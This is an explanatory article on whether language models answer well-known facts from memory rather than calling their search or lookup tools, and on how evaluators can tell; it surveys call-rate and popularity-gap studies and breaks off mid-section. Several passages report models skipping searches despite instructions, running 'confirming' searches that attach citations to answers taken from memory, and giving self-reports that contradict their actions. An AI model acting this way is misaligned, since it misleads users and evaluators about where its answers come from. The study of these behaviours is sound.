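# Do language models answer well-known facts from memory instead of calling their tools, and how can one tell?

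## Memory, tools and well-known facts: what the question means

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which word is likely to come next, until the program predicts a very large body of writing well. Much of that writing states facts, and many of those facts end up in the weights. When asked for the capital of India, a trained model produces "New Delhi" without looking anything up. Memory here means knowledge stored in the weights during training, which researchers also call parametric knowledge. It doesn't include the notes or chat history that some AI agents keep.

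Developers also connect models to tools such as search engines, databases and calculators. A model with a tool can answer "New Delhi" from memory or by using the tool, and the answer looks the same either way. How often do models answer from memory when a tool is available? Do they do it more for famous subjects, and how could an outsider tell?

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compared the two routes using an invented person, Kenny McRoy. One model answers a question about his birthday directly. The other writes a database query, receives the date and puts it into a sentence. They also proved that the first route has a limit. A fact that can take any of V values takes log₂ V bits to store, so for facts with no pattern connecting them, the number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Storing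 one of 16,800 possible birth dates takes about 14 bits. Earlier measurements put the practical capacity of language models near 2 bits per weight, so one birthday needs about seven weights. In their experiments, tiny models trained from scratch needed roughly eight more weights for each additional fact, while models that learned to query a database needed no more weights beyond about 1,000 facts. With fewer facts than that, even the models with a database memorised its contents, and they then did worse on a database of new facts than a program that always gives the same answer.

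### A tool call, step by step

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a tool call in five steps. Here they are when a user asks a model with a search tool which country a little-known river flows through.

1. The developer's application sends the model the question and a description of the tool: its name, what it does, which inputs it takes. The description becomes ordinary text in the prompt. In Anthropic's *Define tools* that text begins "In this environment you have access to a set of tools".
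2. The model writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and fills in its inputs, in this case a search for the river.
3. The application runs the search. The model itself executes nothing. (For some tools, web search among them, the model's provider can do this part on its own servers.)
4. The application sends everything back: the description, the question, the call and the tool's reply.
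5. The model continues this longer text, with a final answer or with another call.

Skipping means answering at step 2 without calling a tool that was available and relevant. Step 5 matters as much, because the model reads the tool's reply in the text with the same weights as before, and the procedure does not require its answer to repeat that reply.

### Required, forbidden or left to the model

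A developer can take the choice at step 2 away from the model. OpenAI offers four main settings. With "auto", the default, the model can make any number of calls, including none. With "required", it must make at least one. The developer can also name a function the model must call, or use "none" to prevent all calls. Anthropic has the same four settings under slightly different names. Evaluators use these settings to create three kinds of run. In a free-choice run, the tool is available and the model decides whether to call it. In a forced-tool run, the model must call the tool before answering. In a closed-book run, the model has no tools, so its score shows what it can answer from memory.

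In the forced-tool run, several recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reject any request that forces a call, so an evaluator has to ask for the call in the prompt and then check that it happened. Others, such as Haiku 5.5, accept the request but skip their thinking, the working text that a model writes before it answers or acts. The closed-book run has a smaller problem if the tools stay listed and calls are forbidden. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Opus 5.5 still receives 286 tokens (word fragments) of tool instructions, on top of the tool descriptions, so removing the tools altogether is the better design.

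*Tool choice* (Albert, 2024), a worked example for developers that now runs on Claude Haiku 5.5, gave the model a mock search tool and let it choose when to use it. The model answered questions about the colour of the sky and the winner of the 2022 Super Bowl from memory, but called the search tool for questions about the most recent Super Bowl and the most recent Miami Grand Prix. However, the prompt had told it to use its existing knowledge where it could. When given a calculator and no such advice, the same model used the calculator to add four and two. These single demonstrations don't show how often either behaviour occurs, but they do show that a model can err towards either memory or tools.

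Anthropic describes direct answers "for stable knowledge" as the default, and adds that a sentence in the developer's instructions can make the model call its tools more or less readily. A call rate, the share of questions on which the model calls the tool at least once, therefore describes a model together with its prompt. Anthropic's web search documentation assigns news, prices and facts that may have changed to the search engine, and established facts to memory. This division depends mainly on how stable a fact is, not on how well known it is. The country an obscure river is in, for example, is an established fact, but the model's weights may well not contain it. The same documentation also lists information outside the training data as a reason to search, but the wording of a question about a river doesn't show whether the answer was in that data.

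### Why memory favours well-known subjects

Each time a fact appears in the training text, training adjusts the weights slightly towards reproducing it. "New Delhi" appears near "India" and "capital" in a great many documents, whereas a small river may appear in only three. Because the weights can store only so much, the model tends not to retain rare facts as well as common ones.

The classic measurement is PopQA. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) took facts of 16 types from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and turned them into some 14,000 questions. They used the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject as a proxy for its popularity, meaning how well known it is. Questions about popular subjects are common items, and the rest are rare items. Without any retrieved text, the best GPT-3 model at the time correctly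 answered about 35% of all the questions but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular. A far smaller model managed 15% on those same 4,000, so greater size helped little with rare items. PopQA tested models from memory, and later with a retrieved passage that a program pasted into the prompt, but it never let a model choose whether to search.

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, got closer to the cause by training small models, of up to 1 billion weights, on a copy of Wikipedia in which they had labelled the mentions of people, places and things. The labels let them count how often a question's subject and answer appeared together in the training text. Their models scored 7.4% on PopQA overall and 66% on the questions whose subject and answer often appeared together.

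A model thus won't necessarily recall a given fact about a famous subject. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) used 557 questions and found that a subject's prominence raised recall of names strongly but recall of founding dates only weakly, which suggests that each fact needs enough mentions of its own. Page views predicted recall better than the number of Wikipedia language editions did.

Larger models have reached further into rare subjects than Mallen and colleagues expected at any practical size. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested recall of scholarly references and fitted an S-shaped curve relating recall to a weighted sum of the logarithms of model size and the topic's frequency in the training text. Models at the bottom of the curve fabricate, those on the slope improve steadily, and those at the top have little left to gain. The curve explains about 60% of the variation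 among the 16 models used to fit it, and it implies that larger models improve mostly by recalling more about rare topics. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on rare facts for which sources record more than one account. The three strongest models nearly always recalled at least one of the recorded answers, but the best open-weight model gave the full set only 52% of the time.

The effect of a subject's popularity also varies by model. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, had three models write down all they could about a subject and measured what share of the facts in a reference collection appeared in the output. They used the number of Wikidata entries on a subject as a proxy for its popularity.

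| Share of reference facts produced | Low popularity | Middle | High popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

Llama 4 Scout produced so little about any subject that the subject's fame made hardly any difference. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a popularity effect measured in one model will appear in another.

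A model that answers a question wrongly may still have stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and asked it to continue. To test recall, they asked four plain questions, two in each direction (where did Oasis first play; who first played at the Boardwalk club), and counted a fact as recalled only if most of the model's responses to each question were correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but, without thinking, failed to recall 26–34% of them. For Gemini 3 Pro, storage differed little between the most and least viewed fifths of pages (99.5% against 94.5%), but recall of stored facts differed much more (84.6% against 63.3%). Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty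 shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for general readers, compare a fact that was never stored to an empty shelf and a stored fact that can't be recalled to a lost key.

The recall test is strict, since a model fails if it can answer in only one direction, and it uses facts from Wikipedia, which models are likely to have stored. Even so, the finding matters for how to run a closed-book test. With thinking switched on, Gemini 3 Pro's gap between popular and rare facts shrank from about 21 points to 12.5. A closed-book test without thinking will therefore understate what a thinking model can recall, especially for rare facts.

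### Four ways to arrive at an answer

Put the two running questions to a model with a search tool, and four different things can happen.

| What the model does | Example | Source of the answer | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the tool | Capital of India: it writes "New Delhi" at once | Memory | None |
| Calls and uses the reply | Country of the river: a page places it in Peru, and the model answers "Peru" | The reply | One or more |
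| Calls and ignores the reply | Country of the river: a page places it in Peru, and the model answers "Brazil" | Memory | One or more |
| Makes a confirming search | Capital of India: it searches for support for "New Delhi", then gives that answer | Memory | One or more |

A grader who sees only a correct "New Delhi" cannot tell which row produced it. The record of tool calls doesn't help much either. The table shows that the model ignored a reply only because its memory and the page disagree. If its memory had also held "Peru", the record would look the same whether the model used the reply or ignored it. A search made to confirm a remembered answer also usually looks like an ordinary search, unless the query contains the answer. To tell these cases apart, one has to ask whether the answer would have changed if the reply had been different.

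A count of calls can detect only skipping. Suppose a model calls its tool on 80 of 100 questions. Twenty answers did not come from the tool, and the other 80 could be any mixture of the remaining three rows. The share of skips is therefore the minimum share of answers that did not come from the tool, and the true share may be much higher. A closed-book run helps by showing whether the model could have answered from memory, but it doesn't show whether the model did so when the tool was available.

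A model that answers correctly without calling a tool may have guessed the answer rather than remembered it. On PopQA's questions about which country something is in, Mallen and colleagues found high accuracy and no trend with popularity, which they attributed to clues in the names. For example, a model might guess that a river with a Finnish-looking name is in Finland.

### When the source matters

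Skipping the search hardly matters for a fact like New Delhi being the capital of India. The fact is stable, the model has learned it well, and a search takes time and costs money. Retrieval can also introduce errors. When Mallen and colleagues added a retrieved passage to every prompt, it corrected GPT-3's wrong answers on 17% of the questions but made its right answers wrong on 10%. They got their best result by retrieving only for subjects below a popularity threshold. Answering a settled, well-known fact from memory can therefore be the right choice, and a high rate of skipped searches on such questions is not in itself a defect.

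Skipping a tool call is a mistake when the model needs the tool to answer the question well enough. A model can need the tool even for a well-known fact, because facts change while the model's weights stay fixed after training. For example, the head of a large country's government is as popular a subject as its capital but changes far more often. Giordano and Razniewski sorted 100 randomly drawn subjects and judged that the facts about 25 of them were likely to change, some quite soon.

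Users may also want sources they can check. Claude's web search returns answers with cited sources, while an answer from memory has none. A confirming search complicates this distinction because it can attach a citation to an answer the model would have given anyway. An evaluator who wants to measure how well a model searches, but asks about the capitals of large countries, may end up measuring memory instead, and the scores on such common questions may overstate how well the tool works.

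## Why scores differ between common and rare items

When a model can choose whether to call its tool, its score on any group of questions blends two accuracies. Write s for the share of questions on which it skips the tool, m for its accuracy on those questions, and t for its accuracy on the questions where it calls the tool. Then

accuracy = s × m + (1 − s) × t

This is true by definition, so it holds for any model and any benchmark. It shows how a model can do better on common items than on rare ones even when its tool works equally well for both. Here is an invented model with t = 0.8 for both kinds of item.

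| Group | s | m | t | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common items | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.57 + 0.32 = 89% |
| Rare items | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.02 + 0.72 = 74% |
| Rare items, if skipped as often as common ones | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.12 + 0.32 = 44% |

The model scores 15 points higher on common items, although the search engine handles obscure subjects no worse. These scores therefore don't measure the search engine's quality. The invented model chooses sensibly, since it seldom relies on its poor memory of rare subjects. If it skipped the search on rare items 60% of the time too, the gap would grow to 45 points.

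The same formula can be written as accuracy = t + s × (m − t). Skipping raises a group's score if m is higher than t and lowers it if m is lower. In the example, it raises the score by 9 points on common items and lowers it by 6 on rare ones. The size of a gap therefore doesn't measure how often a model skips. If m were 0.8 on common items, the same as t, the model would score 80% on them however often it skipped.

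Because t covers every answer that follows a call, it does not measure the quality of the tool. It includes answers where the model ignored the tool's reply and answers the model already had in mind and searched only to confirm. Memory can therefore raise t on common items and create a gap between common and rare items, even if the model never skips a call.

### Skipped questions may be easier

If the invented model had always called the tool, it would have scored 80% on common items only if the tool did equally well on the questions where the model skipped it. Nobody measured that. A model may skip the tool on questions it finds easy, and those may be easy for a search engine too. If searching would have correctly answered 97% of the common items where the model skipped the tool, always searching would have scored 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.8, or about 90%. Skipping would then have lowered the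 model's score by about a point instead of raising it by nine.

Real models do seem to select this way. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts from real users to four models, with search optional. They then reran the prompts that had led to a search, this time with search switched off. An automated judge rated the factuality of each response on a scale up to 5.

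| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality, searched prompts | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it chose not to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Searching raised GPT-5.3-chat's score from 2.81 to 3.50 on the prompts where it searched. That is still below its 3.97 on the prompts where it didn't search, so comparing only those two scores could wrongly suggest that searching did harm. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, though, searching did slightly lower factuality on the prompts where it searched. All four models did better on the prompts where they didn't search, which suggests that they can distinguish, to some degree, the prompts they can handle without searching.

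The ratings are rough, since the judge and human annotators came within one point of each other only 67–77% of the time. More importantly, Amani and colleagues did not force a search on the prompts where the models had skipped it, so their data can't show whether searching would have improved those answers. They also did not sort the prompts by popularity.

### A test on 931 references

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure a popularity gap with search switched on. Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for complete BibTeX entries for 931 scientific papers. A BibTeX entry is the structured record that typesetting software uses to build a reference list. Each prompt gave a paper's title and first author, or both authors if there were two, and each model had its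 own company's web search available.

The papers came from artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and fell into three tiers:

- 393 popular papers, the most cited of 2010–2022, with a median of 500 to 3,567 citations depending on the field
- 347 low-citation papers from 2015–2025, in the bottom quarter of their journal or conference by citations
- 191 recent papers from 2025–2026, most of them uncited and most of them published after the models' training data ended

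The score is the share of correct fields among nine: entry type, author, title, year, venue, volume, issue number, pages and DOI (a permanent identifier). The marking was lenient on the author field, which required only the first author's surname to match, and the prompt had already supplied that name.

| Correct fields | Popular | Low-citation | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 81.4% | 56.9% |
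| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.4% | 77.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 86.8% | 83.4% |
| All three | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

Accuracy was lower for whole entries, with only 50.9% having every field right. The models searched for 97.4% of entries, and only GPT-5 produced usable entries without searching. It skipped the search for 12.2% of the popular papers, which made up 48 of its 49 unsearched entries, and got 85.1% of the fields right across those 49. Gemini left 22 entries unsearched and Claude one, but those responses contained no usable entry and scored zero.

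Rao and Callison-Burch reason that if search made up for gaps in memory, accuracy would be the same in every tier. Because accuracy is 27.7 points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, they conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even with search available.

### Does the gradient come from memory?

Skipping, at least, explains very little of it. For GPT-5 on popular papers, the formula gives 0.917 = 0.122 × 0.851 + 0.878 × t, so t is about 0.926. The searched entries scored 92.6%, higher than the unsearched ones, and the skips pulled the average down by about a point. (This treats all entries as having the same number of fields, which is roughly true.)

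The selection problem applies here too, because the 48 papers for which GPT-5 skipped the search may have been ones where searching would have gone badly. But even if searching would have got every field wrong for all 48, skipping would have added only 10 points to GPT-5's popular score, and the gap between its popular and recent papers is 35 points. Skipping can explain very little of Claude's gap, which was the widest of the three at 38.7 points, because Claude searched for all but one of its 931 entries.

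So the gap lies almost entirely within t. The models may have found the right page for a famous paper but filled in the volume and page numbers from memory. Or search may work better for famous papers, because their details appear on many well-indexed pages. Either would produce high scores for popular papers and low scores for obscure ones.

Most of the study's other measurements could reflect either memory or easier searches. GPT-5 consulted a median of 30 sources for a popular paper and about 65 for the others. A model may stop searching sooner because it already remembers a paper, or because the first page it opens has a complete record. Accuracy on page numbers fell from 93.2% for popular papers to 41.4% for recent ones, while accuracy on authors fell only from 97.3% to 79.8%. A model that doesn't remember a paper must rely on search results, where page numbers are harder to find than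 authors' names.

Rao and Callison-Burch describe models that find the right paper and then reconstruct its record from memory. This may well happen, but as they point out, the companies' interfaces don't show whether a given field came from a retrieved page or from memory. The study therefore can't separate the two explanations, and its conclusion that models rely heavily on memory is stronger than its evidence supports.

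One comparison in the study helps separate the effect of search from that of memory. The recent papers in artificial intelligence date from 2025 and 2026, all after GPT-5's stated knowledge cutoff of October 2024. GPT-5's accuracy was 59.7% on the 2025 papers and 34.6% on the 2026 ones. Memory is unlikely to explain this 25-point difference, since the model had seen none of these papers. A likelier cause is that search engines take time to index new work. Gemini's results also suggest that search matters. It was level with the other two models on popular papers but scored about 27 points higher on recent ones, presumably because its search worked better. Much of the gap between popular and recent papers for GPT-5 and Claude therefore seems to come from search failing on the new ones. It is still unclear how much memory helped them on the popular ones.

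### What a lookup tool changes

The same study tried a better tool, which takes a title, web address or identifier and returns the publisher's deposited record, with no language model composing the text. GPT-5 and Claude could call it alongside web search, and did so for 98.5% of entries.

| Tier | Web search only | With the lookup tool | Lookups that returned a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 92.5% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
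| Low-citation | 79.6% | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| Recent | 55.8% | 60.4% | 85.3% |

The tool found records for low-citation papers about as often as for popular ones, and the gap between the two tiers shrank from 13 points to 7. Many of the missing details were therefore available, but web search had not brought them into the answer. The tool helped less with recent papers, although most lookups returned a record. A record can be incomplete, or describe the wrong paper if the model looked up the wrong one.

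How the record reaches the answer also matters. When Rao and Callison-Burch had a program look up each paper and give the record to the model for a separate round of revision, accuracy across all three models rose from 83.6% to 91.5%. GPT-5 scored 92.5% this way and 86.7% when it made the lookups itself, though the program could start from the paper's web address or identifier, which gave it an advantage. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 deliberately vague citations. In one version, the entry went straight from a computer science database into the output without the model retyping it. Rao and Callison-Burch report that 82.7% of those entries were perfect, against 28.2% with web search alone. Neither result is broken down by popularity, but both show that t can change a lot while the model and its memory stay the same.

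### Running the tool by itself

It is easier to separate the contributions of memory and a tool when the tool's output can be scored without the model. One example is working out a compound's structure from mass spectrometer measurements. The instrument breaks the compound into fragments and weighs them. In *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Asher, Stienstra and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the measurements for 50 well-documented compounds, each with at least 100 linked records in the medical literature database PubMed, and 50 compounds with none. They paired the two groups by mass, number of fragments and measuring conditions, so that the measurements should be about equally hard to interpret.

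The main tool was a generator, a specialist program that takes the measurements and produces a list of candidate structures. These results use the better of the two public generators.

| | Documented compounds | Undocumented compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Model without tools, correct | 52% | 2% |
| Generator alone, correct | 48% | 18% |
| Correct structure anywhere on the generator's list | 58% | 36% |
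| Model with the generator and two helper tools, correct | 86% | 26% |

Both explanations are true here. The tool itself does 30 points better on documented compounds, which the researchers suggest is because the tool's training data contained closer relatives of them. The model widens the gap to 60 points. On documented compounds, the model reached 86% although the generator's list included the right structure only 58% of the time, and 15 of the model's 43 correct answers were not on that list. On undocumented compounds, the model did worse than the list would have allowed.

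The model more likely recalled those 15 structures from memory than worked them out from the measurements. If it could reason that well, it should have identified more than one of the 50 undocumented compounds without tools. Here, it used its memory after receiving the tool's output. The groups are small enough that each compound is worth two points, and the researchers work for Matterworks, which develops a competing generator. The comparison also covers only one model, and the number of PubMed records is only a proxy for what the model saw in training. Still, this is the clearest demonstration here that a model can combine a tool with memory in a way that inflates scores on common items.

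### A gap without any skipping

In *Think Before You Link*, Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) studied entity linking, the task of deciding which person, place or thing a piece of text refers to. They gave models a passage in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil or Vietnamese with an accompanying picture, and asked them to name the English Wikipedia article for a marked word or phrase. In early trials the smallest models often answered without searching despite instructions to search, so the researchers forced the first search in every run where the tool was available, which makes s zero by design.

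For the best system, an 8-billion-parameter thinking model, search raised accuracy by 3.8 points overall, to 87.9%, and by 18.8 points, to 63.9%, for the 5% of subjects with articles in the fewest languages. Search therefore helped far more where memory was weak, narrowing the gap between this rare group and the full set from about 39 points to 24. The remaining gap cannot come from the model skipping search. In 72% of the system's errors, the right article never appeared in the search results, and in another 23.5% the model rejected the right article. These shares cover errors on common and rare subjects together, but they suggest that the main problem was finding and choosing the right article.

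A version of the same model without thinking showed the opposite risk. Searching by keyword lowered its accuracy by 4.9 points overall but raised it by 8 to 13 points on four of the rare groups. In the formula, m was higher than t on common items and lower on rare ones. The model ran three or four searches per question, and Pengpun and colleagues think the large number of results distracted it from answers it already knew. A model like that would do better to answer common items without searching.

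### When memory writes the query

Memory can also influence what a search returns. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar on 80 Italian shopping questions, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. They collected 19,200 answers, half with search on and half with it off, and measured each brand's popularity by how often Italians searched for its name on Google.

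A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 with search off and 0.89 more with search on, so web access made no measurable difference to popular brands' advantage. Skipped searches are not the main reason here either, since GPT searched in 98% of the calls that allowed it and Perplexity in all of them, though Gemini searched in only 44%.

Memory can shape an answer that looks well supported by its sources. The brands that GPT mentioned appeared in at least one returned source 95.5% of the time. But GPT had often put a brand's name into its first query, before it had seen any results, and a search for a brand tends to return pages about that brand. For travel questions, this was true of 7% of the mentions in the least popular fifth of brands and 45% in the most popular fifth. For insurance questions, the share rose only from 1% to 8%.

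These recommendations have no right answer to score against. Popular brands may deserve some of their advantage, and they also appear all over the web, so a model that relied entirely on search results might favour them just as much. The study does give a reason to doubt that memory and search quality are always separate explanations.

### Other reasons for a gap

Search programs also do better on common subjects than on rare ones. Many are dense retrievers, neural networks that turn questions and passages into lists of numbers and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier tests on simple factual questions in which dense retrievers worked mainly for common subjects seen in training and did much worse than plain keyword search. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) investigates whether retrievers favour passages containing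 the answer one would expect. If they do, a search program's training may influence the results before the language model reads them.

Better retrieval can't be the whole explanation, however. In *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, Havaldar and Santus (2026) removed the search step by pasting the opening paragraph of the correct Wikipedia page into the prompt. They asked six models multiple-choice questions about 2,135 public companies from 15 stock indices. All six models became more accurate, but they still tended to do better on companies from markets where they had already done well, such as the United States. But the correct answers came from the fact box on each Wikipedia page, and the opening paragraph may omit some of those facts, perhaps more often for little-known companies.

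Shared names also cause errors on rare subjects. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) found in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* that less popular subjects more often share a name with something else. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and among about 41,000 rivers with an English article, 3,293 names belonged to more than one river. A model asked about an obscure Colorado River may answer about the famous one, whether it relies on memory or search. In one of Pengpun and colleagues' examples, the model had to identify "Kinabalu", which referred to a Malaysian constituency. The search listed the city of Kota Kinabalu first and the constituency ninth, and the model chose the city. In that study, though, such confusions explained only a small part of the gap between rare and other subjects. They accounted for about 3 points of the 31.1% error rate on rare subjects and just over 1 point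 of the 8.4% rate on the rest.

The effect of a paper's age on scores is easy to mistake for the effect of its obscurity. A new paper has few citations, but it may also be missing from both the model's memory and the search engine's index, even if it later becomes well known. In the bibliography study, even the popular and low-citation tiers differ in age, since the popular papers stop at 2022 and the low-citation ones run to 2025. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of popularity alone needs common and rare items from the same years.

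Finally, the questions about rare subjects may be harder. *CommonWhy* (2026) controls for this by building its questions about well-known and little-known subjects from the same set of commonsense rules, so that only the subject changes. All the systems it tested still did worse on the little-known subjects, though the best one, OpenAI's o3, scored 68.5% on well-known subjects and 67.9% on little-known ones. A subject's fame may matter much less when the reasoning is the hard part than it does for a question about page numbers.

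All these comparisons depend on how the evaluator decides which items are rare. Pengpun and colleagues used 15 measures, including page views, article length and the number of language editions, and took the lowest 5% on each. On average, two of these groups shared only 37% of their subjects. For natural disasters, Braslavski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between page views on the English and Chinese Wikipedias. Two benchmarks can therefore both show a gap for rare items while testing largely different subjects.

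## Runs with the tool off, forced on, and left to the model

To measure how much skipping a search hurt the model's answers, an evaluator also has to test the model with the search, which Amani and colleagues did not do. A fuller design asks the same model every question three times: with the tool off, with a search forced, and with the choice left to the model.

### Need and utility

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, ran this design on seven models and defined two quantities for judging a call. A model needs the tool for a question if its closed-book score falls below an acceptable level. The tool's utility for that question is the gain in score from calling it:

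u = f − c

Here c is the closed-book score and f is the forced-tool score, both between 0 and 1. Since f can't exceed 1, the utility u can't exceed 1 − c. Suppose a model writes a paragraph about a river from memory and gets 12 of its 20 claims right, then 17 of 20 after a search. Its closed-book score is 0.6, and the search has a utility of 0.25 out of a possible 0.4. For the capital of India, the closed-book score is already 1, so a search can only match that score or lower it. The same is true of the many other questions about well-known subjects that models answer perfectly from memory.

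Need depends only on the model and the question, while utility also depends on the tool. A model may need a search to answer a question about an obscure river, but the search won't help if no page mentions the river.

Taking the larger of c and f on each question gives the best score any pattern of calls could reach. No model can use this as a rule, because it would have to know both results before deciding whether to call the tool.

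### Seven models with a search engine

In the main task, Wu and colleagues took 500 names of people, places and things from real ChatGPT conversations and asked each model, "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about" the name. GPT-4o then split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the web, and the score is the share of claims it judged correct. Only 262 of the 500 names have a Wikipedia page, so the set includes many obscure ones. These are five of the seven models:

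| Model | Closed-book | Forced search | Free choice | Call rate | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.85 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |

Mistral never searched, and scored 13 points lower than when forced to. Gemma searched for almost everything and scored the same as when forced to. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B searched at nearly the same rate. GPT-5.5 skipped 68% of the searches but lost only about a point, since it could already recall most of what they would have returned. GPT-OSS-120B lost four points, but it chose its searches well. By searching for 30% of the names, it gained 11 of the 15 points it would have gained by searching every time, whereas searching for a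 random 30% would have gained only four or five.

The best-possible scores are probably somewhat too high, because scores vary by chance from run to run, and picking the higher of two raises the average even if the tool does nothing. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which Wu and colleagues had to run at a setting that makes its output more random. Some of the 8-point gap between 0.86 and 0.94 may be due to chance.

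A model's call rate also varies from task to task. On 314 short factual questions, such as who performed at the 2024 Super Bowl halftime show, Mistral searched 80% of the time, and the other five open models searched every time. On 500 real user requests, Mistral searched 44% of the time. It may have skipped some searches on the factual questions because the prompt asks what the model knows, which could be read as a request to answer from memory.

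On the short factual questions, forcing GPT-5.5 to search lowered its score from 0.65 to 0.57. Poor search results alone can't explain the drop, because all six open models, including one with only 3 billion weights, scored between 0.62 and 0.76 with a forced search. One possible cause is the 512-token limit on each output, which Wu and colleagues say may understate the value of tools for models that reason at length. Another is the outdated answer key. It names Warren Buffett as chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway, a post he left at the end of 2025, so a model is marked wrong if it searches and finds his successor, but right if it recalls Buffett from training. Evaluators need to check the key before comparing closed-book and forced-tool scores.

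In the other three tasks, the models had a calculator, and most used it on nearly every plain multiplication, whether or not they needed it. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, likewise found that models did not call tools less often on mathematics problems they could reliably solve without them.

### When a search makes the answer worse

For GPT-OSS-120B, Wu and colleagues sorted the 500 names into three bands by score: up to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.9, and above 0.9. They counted names in the top band as not needing a search.

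| Closed-book result | Names | Moved to a higher band with forced search | Moved to a lower band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search needed | 350 | 154 (44%) | 8 (2%) |
| Search not needed | 150 | – | 48 (32%) |

The remaining 290 names, 58% of the total, stayed in the same band. Searching often helped when the model needed it, but made the answer worse in about a third of the cases where it didn't. The second figure probably overstates the harm, because an answer in the top band can only stay there or fall. Some of the 150 top-band answers would also have dropped if the judge had scored a fresh closed-book answer to the same prompts. Repeating the closed-book run would show how many of the 48 drops were due to the search.

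Searching can make an answer worse. Asked about "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B described the colour from memory, and every claim was correct. When it searched, the results were about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and a women's team in New Jersey. The model wrote about the two clubs instead, and its score fell to 0.58.

On the real user requests, GPT-OSS-120B scored an average of 0.53 with search off and 0.45 when forced to search. It scored highest, at 0.57, when it was free to choose, and it then searched for 38% of the requests.

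Searching can also lead a model to answer a question that has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. "What is the capital of Georgia?", for example, counts as unanswerable because it could mean the country or the US state. When the models were allowed up to ten searches, their average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer fell from 54% to about 48%. Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 61% to 28%. The average for the other eight fell by only two or three points, so for most models the gain on answerable questions was much larger than the loss on unanswerable ones.

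### Predicting need from inside the model

If models misjudge when to search, a separate program might judge better. Asking a model whether it needs help with a question doesn't work well. When Wu and colleagues asked each model this in three different wordings, the replies changed with the wording, and GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help.

They then trained a small neural network for each open model to predict whether a search was needed from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing the prompt. The network used the activations at the last word of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Given one name that needed a search and one that didn't, the network ranked the two correctly 78–80% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B and the two Qwen models, and 62–65% of the time for Gemma and Llama. For Mistral, the figure was 55%,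 which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

Letting this network decide when to search raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.72 to 0.76, the same score as searching every time, with 28% fewer searches. The network also raised Mistral's score from 0.70 to 0.79 by searching for 73% of the names. Searching for a random 73% would have done about as well, so Mistral's gain came from the searches themselves rather than from the network choosing well when to search.

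Wu and colleagues were less successful at predicting utility. A model's activations can reflect what it knows, but they contain little information about what a search engine will return.

### Does popularity govern the call?

Wu and colleagues didn't sort the names by popularity, so none of these results shows whether models skip the search more often for famous subjects. Chen, Siu and colleagues tested this directly in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), using PopQA, the question set that comes with Wikipedia page views. The prompt allowed the models to use tools when helpful but didn't require it.

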